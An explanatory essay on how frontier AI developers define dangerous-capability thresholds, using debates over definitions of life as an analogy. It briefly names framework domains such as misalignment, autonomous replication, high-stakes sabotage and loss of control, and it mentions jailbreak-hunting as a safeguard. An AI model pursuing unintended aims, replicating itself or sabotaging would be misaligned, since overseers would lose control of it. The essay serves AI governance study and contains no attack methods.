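# Checklist, Prototype or Theory: How to Define Dangerous-Capability Thresholds for AI

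## What a capability threshold is and what it sets in motion

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (securities filing, quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), rather than on what it had observed in its existing models.

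A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. Most appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which AI capabilities would call for which safeguards. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.) Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois among the states that have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

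Thresholds let developers make some decisions early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc. It adds that some hazards take a lot of time and money to guard against, so a developer that waits until its model turns out to be dangerous will start that work late.

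### From threat model to trigger

Nearly every framework deals with the worry that an AI model could help someone with a little scientific training make a biological weapon. That worry passes through five stages before it changes what a company does.

The threshold starts as a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specified harm. Here, the account might begin with a person who has an undergraduate science degree and wants to make and release a known biological agent, but is held back by a lack of know-how. An AI model supplies that know-how at the points where a textbook or search engine would have left the person stuck, and the attack succeeds. From this account, a drafter can identify which actor matters (a novice rather than a state laboratory) and what kind of help would be dangerous. A different threat model would lead to a different threshold. A well-funded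 team designing a new weapon needs different help, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for that case.

The threshold turns the account into a statement about AI systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's wording, which METR reproduces, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both companies are describing uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. OpenAI helpfully names a baseline for the comparison, but whether a system meets either threshold depends mostly on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which have no numbers attached.

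Evaluators can't run the harm itself as an experiment, so they next look for indicators, observable results that they take as evidence that a model meets the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much it helped novices, tested how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open-source biology benchmark. Meeting an indicator is different from meeting the definition, because a model could do very well on biology questions and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. A high score is only a reason to suspect that the model would be useful there.

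Somebody then has to make a determination, a judgement about whether the evidence shows that the threshold has been met. Under a company's own framework, the company usually makes it. The rules for reaching a determination from the evidence are often not very detailed. Anthropic, for example, writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it relies on analysis and argument instead.

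The last stage is the trigger, meaning the duty, review or restriction that starts once the determination is "yes". For the novice-weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least what it calls ASL-3 protections (after the "AI Safety Levels" in its older policy). These include classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from those classifiers, a continuing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and security controls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

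Other triggers are much stronger or weaker than that one. Anthropic once committed to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that more flexible responses had replaced that rule. Earlier that month, Anthropic's policy page described a threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would oblige the company to write an affirmative case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is below a threshold or safe above it. At the current threshold for AI systems that could carry out high-stakes sabotage, the company commits to disclosing its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices, according to GovAI. So "the model has crossed the threshold" can mean that a project stops or that a team writes a document.

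A weakness early in the chain is hard to repair later. If nobody can say how much help is "significant", a better-run trial with more volunteers will measure the uplift more precisely, but the company will still not know whether it exceeds the threshold.

### Kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold, and capability thresholds are only one of them. The example of the novice with the biology degree illustrates how they differ.

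A training compute threshold would single out for closer review every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, regardless of its abilities in biology. Compute is easy to measure, and lawmakers use it to define which models a law covers. It serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. But the proxy is imprecise, and better algorithms keep making it less precise, since developers can now produce dangerous abilities with smaller training runs than people once thought necessary.

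Risk thresholds limit the probability and severity of harm. One might cap the yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack killing more than some number of people. This is the most direct kind of threshold, because harm is what everyone cares about. Aviation regulators set acceptable rates of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have decades of flights to count and engineers understand the failure modes well. There is no such record for AI-assisted weapons, so the estimate the rule depends on would be mostly guesswork.

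A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, or can help somebody do. Anthropic's threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds is an example. To set an outcome threshold, a developer identifies a result it regards as intolerable and a set of scenarios leading to it, then asks whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta uses outcome thresholds. One of its intolerable outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario leading to that outcome, small groups of such people reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures.

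Capability thresholds became the most common kind in company frameworks as a compromise. They are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and developers can test for them today, whereas they cannot really test for a probability of catastrophe. The Forum acknowledges that a capability alone leaves out how people will use the system after release, which can change how much damage the same capability does.

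Experts outside the companies seem to want several kinds of threshold at once. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 specialists in AI policy and research, using 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether development should pause. They also widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked outright whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey is better evidence of which thresholds experts prefer than of whether they want any.

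The same survey brings out an ambiguity that causes trouble in practice. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by model capabilities *and* adequate mitigations together, while noting that others use the term for capabilities alone. On the combined reading, a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon might still count as under the threshold if its safeguards were good enough. On the plain reading it is over the threshold, and the safeguards are the response. The plain reading is the one in use from here on, because it keeps the question "what can this model do?" apart from the question "have we dealt with it?" (The survey has another term, "red lines", for capabilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.)

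### Who publishes frameworks, and what they cover

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of them had published one. The table is based on METR's comparison from that month. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Domains covered | Capability thresholds? |
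|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; AI research; cyber operations | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Yes |
| Magic | Cyberoffense; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Yes |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Yes |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | Yes |
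| Microsoft | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Yes |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | No |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination | No |
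| NVIDIA | Cyber offense; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | No |

Every row except Cohere's lists biological or chemical weapons, and nearly as many list cyberattacks. Six list automated AI research. Less common entries include autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself across servers and keep itself running, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

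According to METR's undated list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Any such table goes out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 as current. The policy's thresholds now include the development of chemical and biological weapons by novices and by experts, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

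A company can also have a framework without being firmly bound by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the same number of developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do or check whether it had done it. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

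### Three forms of definition and two errors

Some of that vagueness comes from how drafters define the category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life* surveys several ways to define one, three of which matter for thresholds.

A checklist definition counts something as a member if it meets all, or enough, of a fixed list of criteria. In the strictest version, each criterion is necessary and together they are sufficient. Suppose we define swans as white birds with long necks. This definition is attractive because anyone can apply it, but it includes storks and great egrets and excludes Australia's black swans.

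Under a prototype definition, something belongs to a category if it is similar enough to a typical or reference case. Most people decide whether a bar stool with a low back is a chair by comparing it with an ordinary kitchen chair, not by consulting a list. The reference case can be a real object or an imagined ideal. Either way, somebody has to say which similarities matter, how much, and why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about scientific uses.

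A theory-driven construct is a category defined by its role in an explanation of how something works. Water is the usual example. Alchemists grouped it with *aqua fortis* ("strong water", which is nitric acid) and *aqua regia* ("royal water", a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid). Atomic theory broke up this group by defining water as H₂O, after which looking like water no longer mattered much.

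AI frameworks use all three forms. METR's description of autonomous replication reads like a short checklist: the model can copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn the money to keep running. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a reference case, since it depends on whether a model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on an explanation of how a model could cause severe harm. It traces the main paths to that harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

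Whatever the form, a determination can be wrong either as a false alarm, where a threshold is declared met when it is not, or as a missed crossing, where a threshold is met but not declared. In the biology example, a false alarm puts a harmless model behind filters that hinder students and vaccine researchers, and it takes safety staff away from other work. A missed crossing releases a dangerous model to the public without the protections everyone had agreed it would need.

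Companies face more pressure to make one of these errors than the other. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. There may already be a real case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

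Both errors are defined relative to a threshold, which can itself be in the wrong place. A birdwatcher who applies the swan list perfectly will still reject every black swan. Likewise, an evaluator can test a model perfectly against a badly worded threshold, correctly report that it is below the threshold, and still let through the capability the threshold was meant to catch. Only a better definition can prevent this, however good the testing is.

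Biologists and philosophers have faced this difficulty in trying to define life, because list after list of criteria has included something nonliving or excluded something living. AI developers and lawmakers now tie duties to phrases such as "can replicate autonomously", "is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) and "doubles the pace of AI research". Do these thresholds have the faults that critics found in the lists for life? Would a definition by typical case, or by theory, work better for the people who draft a threshold or judge whether a model has crossed it?

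## Why critics rejected lists as definitions of life

Biology students often first learn to define life with a list. *Definition of Life*, an open textbook chapter from CUNY, asks them to write down the properties that all living things share, on the principle that nonliving things may have some of these properties but living things consistently have all of them. The chapter then gives the example of mules, which are sterile, so a list that includes reproduction excludes an animal that is obviously alive.

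Professional scientists have drawn up lists too. According to the philosopher Machery (2011), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, proposed in 1981 that self-reproduction, evolution and metabolism are each necessary for life and together sufficient for it. Metabolism is the chemistry by which an organism uses energy and materials from its surroundings to run and rebuild itself. In 2002 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed seven "pillars", which Knuuttila and Loettgers (2017) describe in *What are definitions of life good for*: a program held in DNA, improvisation (changing the program through mutation and selection), division into compartments, a supply of energy, regeneration of worn-out parts, adaptability to the surroundings, and "seclusion", which keeps chemical reactions in an organism from interfering with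 one another.

Koshland's list is richer than Crick's but harder to use. A virus has a program, and it improvises, which is why flu vaccines need regular updates. But it gets its energy from the cell it infects. If every pillar is essential, the virus isn't alive. A biologist who disagrees has to decide which pillars are optional, and the list gives no way to do that.

### The working definition used at NASA

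Astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth, tend to prefer a one-sentence definition of life as "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". People call this the NASA definition, though it is less official than the name suggests. Gerald Joyce, who researches the origin of life, explained its history to Mullen (2013) in the interview *Forming a Definition for Life*. Around 1992, a twelve-member panel advising a NASA programme noticed that it kept talking about finding and making life without having settled what the word meant. The members thought a rigorous definition was impossible, but they wanted to know what they were referring to. Nobody voted on the wording, and Joyce says that NASA doesn't use it to choose instruments or award funding. It became famous because Joyce gave it a four-sentence introduction in the foreword to a 1994 book,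 as Cowing (2026) notes in *The Origin, Extension, and Future of the “NASA Definition” of Life*.

The panel's definition has more structure than a textbook list because it centres on one process, Darwinian evolution, and most of the familiar properties follow from it. Joyce points out that evolution already presupposes several of them. A population can't evolve unless its members reproduce, vary and pass on their variations, and they can't do any of that without some sort of metabolism. Other properties, such as movement and photosynthesis, are adaptations that evolution may or may not produce.

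Critics of definitions keep coming back to the same few awkward cases. Crick's list and the NASA definition handle them as follows.

| Case | Crick's three properties | NASA definition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Not alive: it consumes fuel and spreads, but does not evolve | Not alive, for the same reason |
| Crystals | Not alive: they grow and repeat their own pattern, but have no metabolism | Not alive: they do not evolve |
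| Mules | Not alive: they cannot reproduce | Not alive, if the definition applies to individuals |
| Viruses | Not alive: they have no metabolism of their own | Disputed |
| Parasites | Alive | Depends on what "self-sustained" means |

Fire and crystals are a problem mainly for simpler definitions. In *Defining ‘Life’* (2002), Cleland and Chyba point out that definitions based on metabolism have difficulty excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have difficulty excluding crystals. Adding requirements excludes both, which is one reason lists grow. But each added requirement might also exclude something living.

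Joyce answers the mule objection by saying that "capable" describes a population and never an individual, since a single fertile rabbit can't evolve either. Ma's *The essence of life* similarly separates life from living entities. Cleland and Chyba had anticipated this reply and said that it needed to be more than an ad hoc way of protecting a definition. It probably is more than that, because only populations evolve, whatever anyone thinks about mules. But a definition of living populations doesn't directly settle whether an unfamiliar speck under a microscope is alive.

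People who accept the same definition of life can still disagree about whether viruses and parasites meet it, because they interpret "self-sustained" differently. For Joyce it means that all the information needed for evolution must be inside the evolving system. A virus fails because it can't evolve without the host cell, though the virus and the cell together pass. The chemist Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, reports that the panellists gave a different explanation, which is that life must not need an intelligent keeper to provide for it. On that reading a virus has a good claim to pass, since a host cell is not a keeper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the definition might let viruses in, and it gives parasites as a counterexample to the plain claim that life is self-sustaining. A tapeworm fails if "self-sustained" has its everyday meaning but passes under either technical one.

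"Capable" is just as vague. Joyce's laboratory built a system of RNA enzymes (RNA is a chemical relative of DNA) that copies itself, evolves, and contains all the information it needs to do so. By the definition's wording, the system is alive. In 2013, Joyce declined to call it alive because it had not yet evolved any new functions, but that leaves open how capable a system has to be. Joyce compared something that evolves for 40 minutes and disappears with something that evolves for 40 million years until an asteroid wipes it out, and admitted that the threshold "gets a little tricky".

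Cleland and Chyba argue that anyone who dismisses such cases as unimportant exceptions is relying on criteria that are missing from the definition. A person who counts the mule as alive even though it fails the definition must have some other reason for thinking so, and is using that reason, instead of the definition, to decide what is alive.

### Why a list couldn't settle what water is

Cleland, a philosopher, and Chyba, an astrobiologist, think the counterexamples arise because people who try to define life have misunderstood what definitions can do.

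A definition analyzes a concept we already have. "Bachelor" means "unmarried adult man", and nobody needs to study bachelors to find this out, because meeting those conditions is all there is to being one. The definition is vague about how old a boy must be to count, but we can decide the cutoff ourselves. The same goes for fortnights and chairs, which are categories only because people have a use for them.

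Water is a different sort of category, which philosophers call a natural kind. What belongs to it depends on facts about nature, and people can be wrong about those facts. Something can have all the properties by which we normally recognise a natural kind and still not be a member. Bats seemed to resemble birds more than rodents, and in the seventeenth century people debated whether they were birds. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals.

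Before anyone knew about molecules, a person defining water could only have listed properties, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and good for quenching thirst. Someone else could have listed different properties, and without a theory that explained them, the two would have had no way to settle which were essential. Molecular theory settled that question, and it also covers cases that a list would have missed, such as the unfamiliar solid forms that water takes at high pressure. It also explains why stream water and sea water behave differently.

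Cleland and Chyba believe we are in the same position with life. They expect the disagreement to continue until someone has a general theory of living systems, and they don't promise that anyone ever will. Their conclusion also depends on life being a natural kind. If it isn't, they accept that its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

Knuuttila and Loettgers object that the comparison with water is unfair to modern biologists, because Koshland's pillars are based on theory from genetics, thermodynamics and the study of enzymes, while wetness is a surface property. They are right that anyone defining life today knows more about their subject than the person with the glass of water. But a biologist can understand how each pillar works without knowing why the seven belong together, or which of them would appear in life that had started somewhere else.

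### One example of life

All known life descends from a common ancestor. A property that every organism shares might therefore be something life requires, or something organisms merely inherited from that ancestor, and it is hard to tell which without a second, unrelated example of life. In a report on the search for other kinds of life, the US National Academies described their list as characteristics of "the one example of life that we know".

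Cleland worries that a definition drawn from a single example will keep people from recognising the next one. Cleland and Chyba describe two kinds of organism that the NASA definition could exclude. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that early cells might have metabolised and loosely reproduced before anything could copy genes exactly, so Darwinian evolution would not yet have begun. Other organisms might evolve by some mechanism that isn't Darwinian. Explorers who found either kind would be unlikely to declare it lifeless just because of a definition's wording. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* compares searching with the NASA definition to playing darts by aiming only at the bullseye, when other parts of the board also score well.

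People have failed to recognise life before. *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe’s Possibilities* says that they blamed infections on "bad air" for many centuries, until cell theory and germ theory showed in the nineteenth century that microbes were responsible. But this is better evidence that a theory helps than that a definition does harm, because doctors who believed in bad air weren't using a strict definition of life.

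Having only one example of life may be less of an obstacle than Cleland thinks. *Life's Mechanism* points out that Darwin and Wallace knew only life on Earth, yet produced a successful general theory of how living things evolve, which later discoveries in genetics filled in. Theorising can therefore begin before anyone finds life elsewhere. But the genetic discoveries were also about life on Earth. They increased confidence that the theory was true here, but did much less to show that life elsewhere would have to work the same way.

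Knuuttila and Loettgers think Cleland puts researchers in a double bind. They mustn't define life, because definitions are the wrong tool, and they can't yet trust a theory of life, because it would rest on a single example. As a way out, Cleland suggests using tentative criteria, rather than a definition, to look for anomalies that resemble familiar life but are neither clearly living nor clearly nonliving. These might include microbes on Earth with an unfamiliar biochemistry. Knuuttila and Loettgers add that synthetic biologists are already widening the sample by building biological systems that don't exist in nature.

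### What the Viking landers found

NASA ran into the problem in 1976, when its two Viking landers tested Martian soil for microbes by looking for signs of metabolism. In the Labeled Release experiment, the landers added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil and measured any radioactive gas that came off, which would suggest that something had consumed the nutrients. The soil did give off radioactive gas, and Harold Klein, the head of the Viking biology team, wrote in 1978 that without information from other experiments the data "would almost certainly have been interpreted as presumptive evidence of biology".

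Results from an instrument that was not intended to detect life changed people's minds. It heated soil samples to as much as 500°C, analysed the vapour for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that all known life contains, and found none. Cleland and Chyba observe that relying on this result amounted to introducing a second, biochemical definition of life, under which soil without organic molecules could not contain life. Most scientists came to think that oxidising chemicals in the soil had broken down the nutrients, although a few, including Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, kept arguing for a biological explanation.

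The negative result later looked much weaker. By 2001, researchers had concluded that the instrument would have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. Organic matter from meteorites might also have oxidised into compounds that don't vaporise easily, which the instrument would have had trouble detecting. In 2018 NASA announced that it had found organic molecules in Martian rock 3.5 billion years old. As Parke (2020) explains in *Dimensions of life definitions*, either living things or ordinary chemistry could have produced these molecules.

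On Mars, a test based on one definition came out positive and a test based on another came out negative, and scientists could not use either definition to decide which result to believe. To interpret the results, they had to know how Martian soil affects nutrients and what happens to carbon on the planet's surface. A theory of life would not have been enough, because some of the missing knowledge was about soil chemistry and the limits of an instrument. But it might have helped the designers choose, before the launch, a measurement that distinguishes life from chemistry that looks like it.

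### Benner's "definition-theory" and Cleland's answer

Benner believes that scientists already have enough theory to choose such a measurement. He agrees with Cleland and Chyba that a definition is useful only within a theory that gives its terms meaning, and he argues that the NASA definition has such a theory. The definition rests on the belief that anything with the attributes of life must be chemical and must have come about through Darwinian evolution. This is an empirical claim that could be false. Benner says we would revise the definition at once if space travellers met talking beings made of pure energy. We exclude such beings today because we don't believe they could exist.

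Benner also describes how humans could stop counting as life under the NASA definition. If parents could choose DNA sequences to help their children survive and have those sequences put into the family line, humans would be improving their genes by foresight, which Darwinian evolution doesn't allow. He responds that we should perhaps start thinking about a better definition-theory.

Benner (2021), in *Universal Theory of Life, a debate*, uses his own term, "definition-theory", to set his approach apart from lists. Like Cleland, he rejects lists, describing them as probably no more than a record of what "human definers think is important" in the one example of life they know. He proposes instead that living systems can reproduce with errors that are themselves reproducible. Many chemical processes, from crystallisation to combustion, replicate imperfectly, but few also copy the imperfections,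 and natural selection cannot work without that.

From this he derives something to look for. A genetic molecule has to be able to change in its details without changing how it behaves overall. Most molecules can't do this. Replacing one amino acid in a protein can make it clump together and drop out of solution, as happens in sickle cell anaemia. DNA can do it because a repeating electrical charge runs along its backbone and dominates its physical behaviour, whatever the sequence. Benner and his colleagues argue that any genetic molecule in water would need a repeating charge like this, so a Mars mission could search for one and wouldn't have to wait years to see whether something evolved. (He presents the long wait as the reason Cleland and Chyba find the definition useless. In fact they had said that this objection wasn't decisive on its own, and that future work might get round it.)

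Cleland answered Benner in a comment beneath the 2021 essay. She called "definition-theory" at best an oxymoron, because definitions analyse our concepts while theories explain the world. In her view, Benner wants something as brief as a definition with the authority of a theory. A real theory combines principles with basic concepts, as Newton's laws do with force and mass, whereas his sentence about errors resembles a definition mainly in being short. As a counterexample, she pointed out that computer programs can reproduce with copyable errors, yet Benner holds that life is entirely chemical. He could add the word "chemical", but he would then have to say which chemical mechanisms count. His sentence also doesn't explain how living things keep themselves going, a question he had deliberately set aside.

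Her last objection qualifies the story about water. Even the purest water contains more than single H₂O molecules, because some split into ions and others join into clusters. Water also expands when it freezes, which a single molecule does not do. Chemists understand water because molecular theory explains how the stuff in lakes and bottles behaves, and they never needed a perfect one-item test for what counts as water. If that is right, a theory of life might explain a great deal and still leave some borderline cases unresolved.

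Benner and Cleland disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both reject lists and want a theory, and Cleland grants that Benner's sentence may be a promising first principle for one. They disagree about whether it's good enough to rely on yet. Benner's proposal gives engineers a specific molecule to look for and a reason to look for it, and a charge-free genetic molecule that worked in water would disprove it. No list of properties offers that much. But a mission carrying only his detector could land next to the sort of life Cleland worries about and miss it.

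### Machery's dilemma

Machery thinks that people should stop trying to define life. A definition must capture either the everyday concept or a scientific one, and he argues that defining the everyday concept is impossible and defining a scientific one is pointless.

The case against defining the everyday concept of life comes from psychology. If people carried definitions in their heads, a word whose definition contains another word should take longer to process than that other word. To murder is to kill intentionally, plus some further conditions, yet experiments found that people process "murder" as quickly as "kill". People also recognise typical members of a category faster than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if every member meets the same conditions. Psychologists disagree about whether concepts are based on likeness to a typical case, something like a small theory, or something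 else, but people don't sort things by necessary conditions on any of the main accounts. So no list of conditions is likely to match people's judgements about what is alive. A philosopher could discard some judgements so that the rest fitted a definition, but there would be many ways to do that and no good reason to prefer one.

A scientific concept can depart from everyday judgement, so a scientific definition of life might be possible, but researchers in different fields need different ones. Those who study the origin of life need a generous definition that covers the simplest early systems. Those who hope to create life in a computer need a demanding one, because critics will say that programs meeting an easy standard aren't really alive. Evolution is a useful criterion in a laboratory, where scientists can watch for it, but a poor one on a short mission to another planet. Machery doubts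 that these fields will ever agree. Combining their definitions wouldn't help either. If something has to satisfy all of them, only the obvious cases may be left, and people can already recognize those without a definition. If it only has to satisfy one, the result is just another definition, with no better claim than the others.

He also notices that when one scientist proposes a technical definition and another replies "but what about flames?", the reply works only because both already agree that flames aren't alive. Since the definition is in dispute, that agreement must come from the everyday concept that the scientists said they were leaving behind. A counterexample therefore works only if people agree about the case before anyone applies the list. A virus can't refute a definition the way a mule can, because everyone agrees that mules are alive but people disagree about viruses.

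The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first, because having several scientific definitions is a problem only for someone who wants exactly one. Machery has some sympathy with letting each field use its own definition. He insists only that this means giving up on finding out which one is *the* definition of life.

### Definitions as working tools

Many defenders of definitions are happy to give up on a single strict definition that everyone accepts. Parke, citing a discussion by Smith, divides the sceptics into three camps. Cleland wants a theory instead of a definition, Machery sees no reason to expect agreement, and the biologist Jack Szostak thinks that research on the origin of life can do without a definition. The reply Parke favours is pluralism, which allows several definitions, even conflicting ones, each suited to a different research programme. She refers readers to Mix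 and to Bich and Green, among others. On this view, most so-called definitions of life are working descriptions that help a particular group plan its research and interpret the results, and were never meant as strict conditions for everyone to accept.

Bich and Green defend operational definitions, which Knuuttila and Loettgers summarise as definitions whose conditions scientists can build, manipulate and test in the laboratory. Someone trying to make a living cell from scratch can use such a definition to decide what to make first and to check whether it worked, even if the definition would misclassify a mule. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* argues that anybody sending a probe to look for life also has to assume some definition.

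Knuuttila and Loettgers think this is only part of the picture, because scientists also define life for reasons that have little to do with experiments or with sorting things into living and nonliving. Some definitions highlight a theoretical idea. One group defines life by autonomy, which excludes viruses, while Dupré and O'Malley define it by collaboration, which includes them. Each definition captures something real about organisms, and biologists can learn from both without choosing. Broad definitions such as Koshland's and NASA's give people from different fields a common language. A chemist and a geneticist may understand "self-sustaining" differently and still use the word to connect their work.

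Astronomers who study planets around other stars use a definition that requires much less. They can't check whether anything there evolves, but they can analyse starlight that has passed through a planet's atmosphere. So they assume only that living things have a metabolism and give off gases, and work out which gases would be hard to explain without life. This is closer to an indicator than a definition, and it takes a good deal of physics and chemistry to tell whether a gas is a sign of life.

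Another way to loosen a definition is to allow degrees. Parke describes an account by Christophe Malaterre with five features, including metabolism and variation, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. This suits the origin of life, where nonliving chemistry presumably became living things gradually. It would also let scientists describe a Martian system that was partway between nonliving and living. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, likewise prefers listing the capabilities that life requires to confining life within a rigid framework.

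These defences justify much of how scientists use lists, but they don't show that a list can separate living things from non-living ones. Knuuttila and Loettgers themselves find it convincing that definitions of life can't do what philosophers traditionally expect of a definition. A loose list does little harm when scientists use it to share ideas or plan experiments, because misclassifying a virus doesn't affect that work. The critics' objections apply in full when scientists need an answer about a particular sample, as the Viking team did with Martian soil.

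### Five faults of lists

Critics have found five separate faults in list definitions of life, though no single critic sets out the case in this form. A definition can have some of these faults without the others. The NASA definition, for instance, does fairly well on the third and badly on the fourth.

1. Counterexamples. The list lets in something that clearly doesn't belong or keeps out something that clearly does. To establish this fault, critics need a case on which people agree before they consult the list.

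2. Unweighted items. Some cases have a few of the listed properties and lack the rest, and the list gives no way to decide which properties matter more.

3. No explanation. Nothing in the list accounts for why its items go together, so it gives no guidance on what else to expect from something that has them, or on how to read two tests that disagree.

4. Too narrow a sample. The people who wrote the list had seen only one kind of example, and couldn't separate what is essential to the category from what is peculiar to that example.

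5. Premature fixing. People settle on the wording before they understand the subject, and then design their searches around it. What they fail to find can't correct the list, because they never looked for it.

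## Stating what the threshold is for before defining it

A voting age of 18 is a number that a parliament chose and could change, not a claim about when people become wise. A wise 16-year-old is therefore not a counterexample to it. Philosophers call this kind of line stipulated. Mules are a counterexample to Crick's list, however, because Crick was trying to describe something that existed long before anyone defined it.

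How much the five faults of list definitions matter for a capability threshold depends on which of these its drafter is doing. Whether a model is able to cause a catastrophe, for example, is a fact about the world. If a developer declares that a model lacks this ability and the model then helps someone kill 10,000 people, the developer was wrong, however carefully it followed its own policy. But people have to decide what counts as a catastrophe, and they have chosen different cutoffs, neither more correct than the other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's framework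 set the cutoff at 100 deaths or $1 billion.

Most capability thresholds combine a stipulation with a belief about what is dangerous. The AI company Magic, for example, set one of its cyber thresholds at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to break critical infrastructure or find new "zero-days", software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. The number is stipulated, since nothing special happens at ten that doesn't happen at nine. But it rests on a belief that attacks this much cheaper would be dangerous and that smaller savings would be tolerable. That belief could be false, because a threefold saving might attract thousands of new attackers, or defenders might patch so quickly that even a twentyfold saving did little harm.

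If a threshold were purely stipulated, three of the five faults would no longer apply. No case could be a counterexample. A narrow sample couldn't mislead anyone about the nature of the category, because the category would have no nature beyond its definition. The threshold would also need no theory behind it, just as nobody needs a theory to explain why the voting age is 18. Unweighted items would still cause trouble, but the drafter could solve that by ruling, for instance, that any two items out of four are enough. Premature fixing would remain a problem, because evaluators who have built their tests around even a stipulated line tend not to look at what falls outside it.

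The other three faults return once the threshold has a purpose. A voting age can't be false, but it can be a poor way to pick out people who are ready to vote. Similarly, if a model well below Magic's tenfold threshold enabled an attack on a power grid, the belief about which models are dangerous would be wrong, even though the definition would still stand. So it helps to find out which part of a threshold a critic disputes. Evidence can settle a dispute about the belief, but more testing won't settle whether a catastrophe starts at 100 deaths or 1,000, because that depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

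### How thresholds differ from definitions of life

A dangerous-capability threshold exists to make somebody act. A biologist can go an entire career without settling whether viruses are alive, but a developer that plans to release a model next month has to decide whether the model crosses the threshold. Leaving that question open usually means releasing the model without the extra safeguards.

This purpose also affects where the line should go. A drafter can weigh the harm from each kind of mistake, whereas a biologist shouldn't count viruses as alive just because the opposite mistake would do more harm. If crossing the threshold triggers a week of extra testing, and a missed crossing could kill thousands of people, the drafter may sensibly set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. If crossing it halts training, false alarms do far more harm, and the drafter needs a higher line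 or better evidence. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were also more cautious about more disruptive responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average support for using capability thresholds was 1.21 for deciding whether to add safeguards, 0.79 for whether to deploy a system, and 0.50 for whether to pause development.

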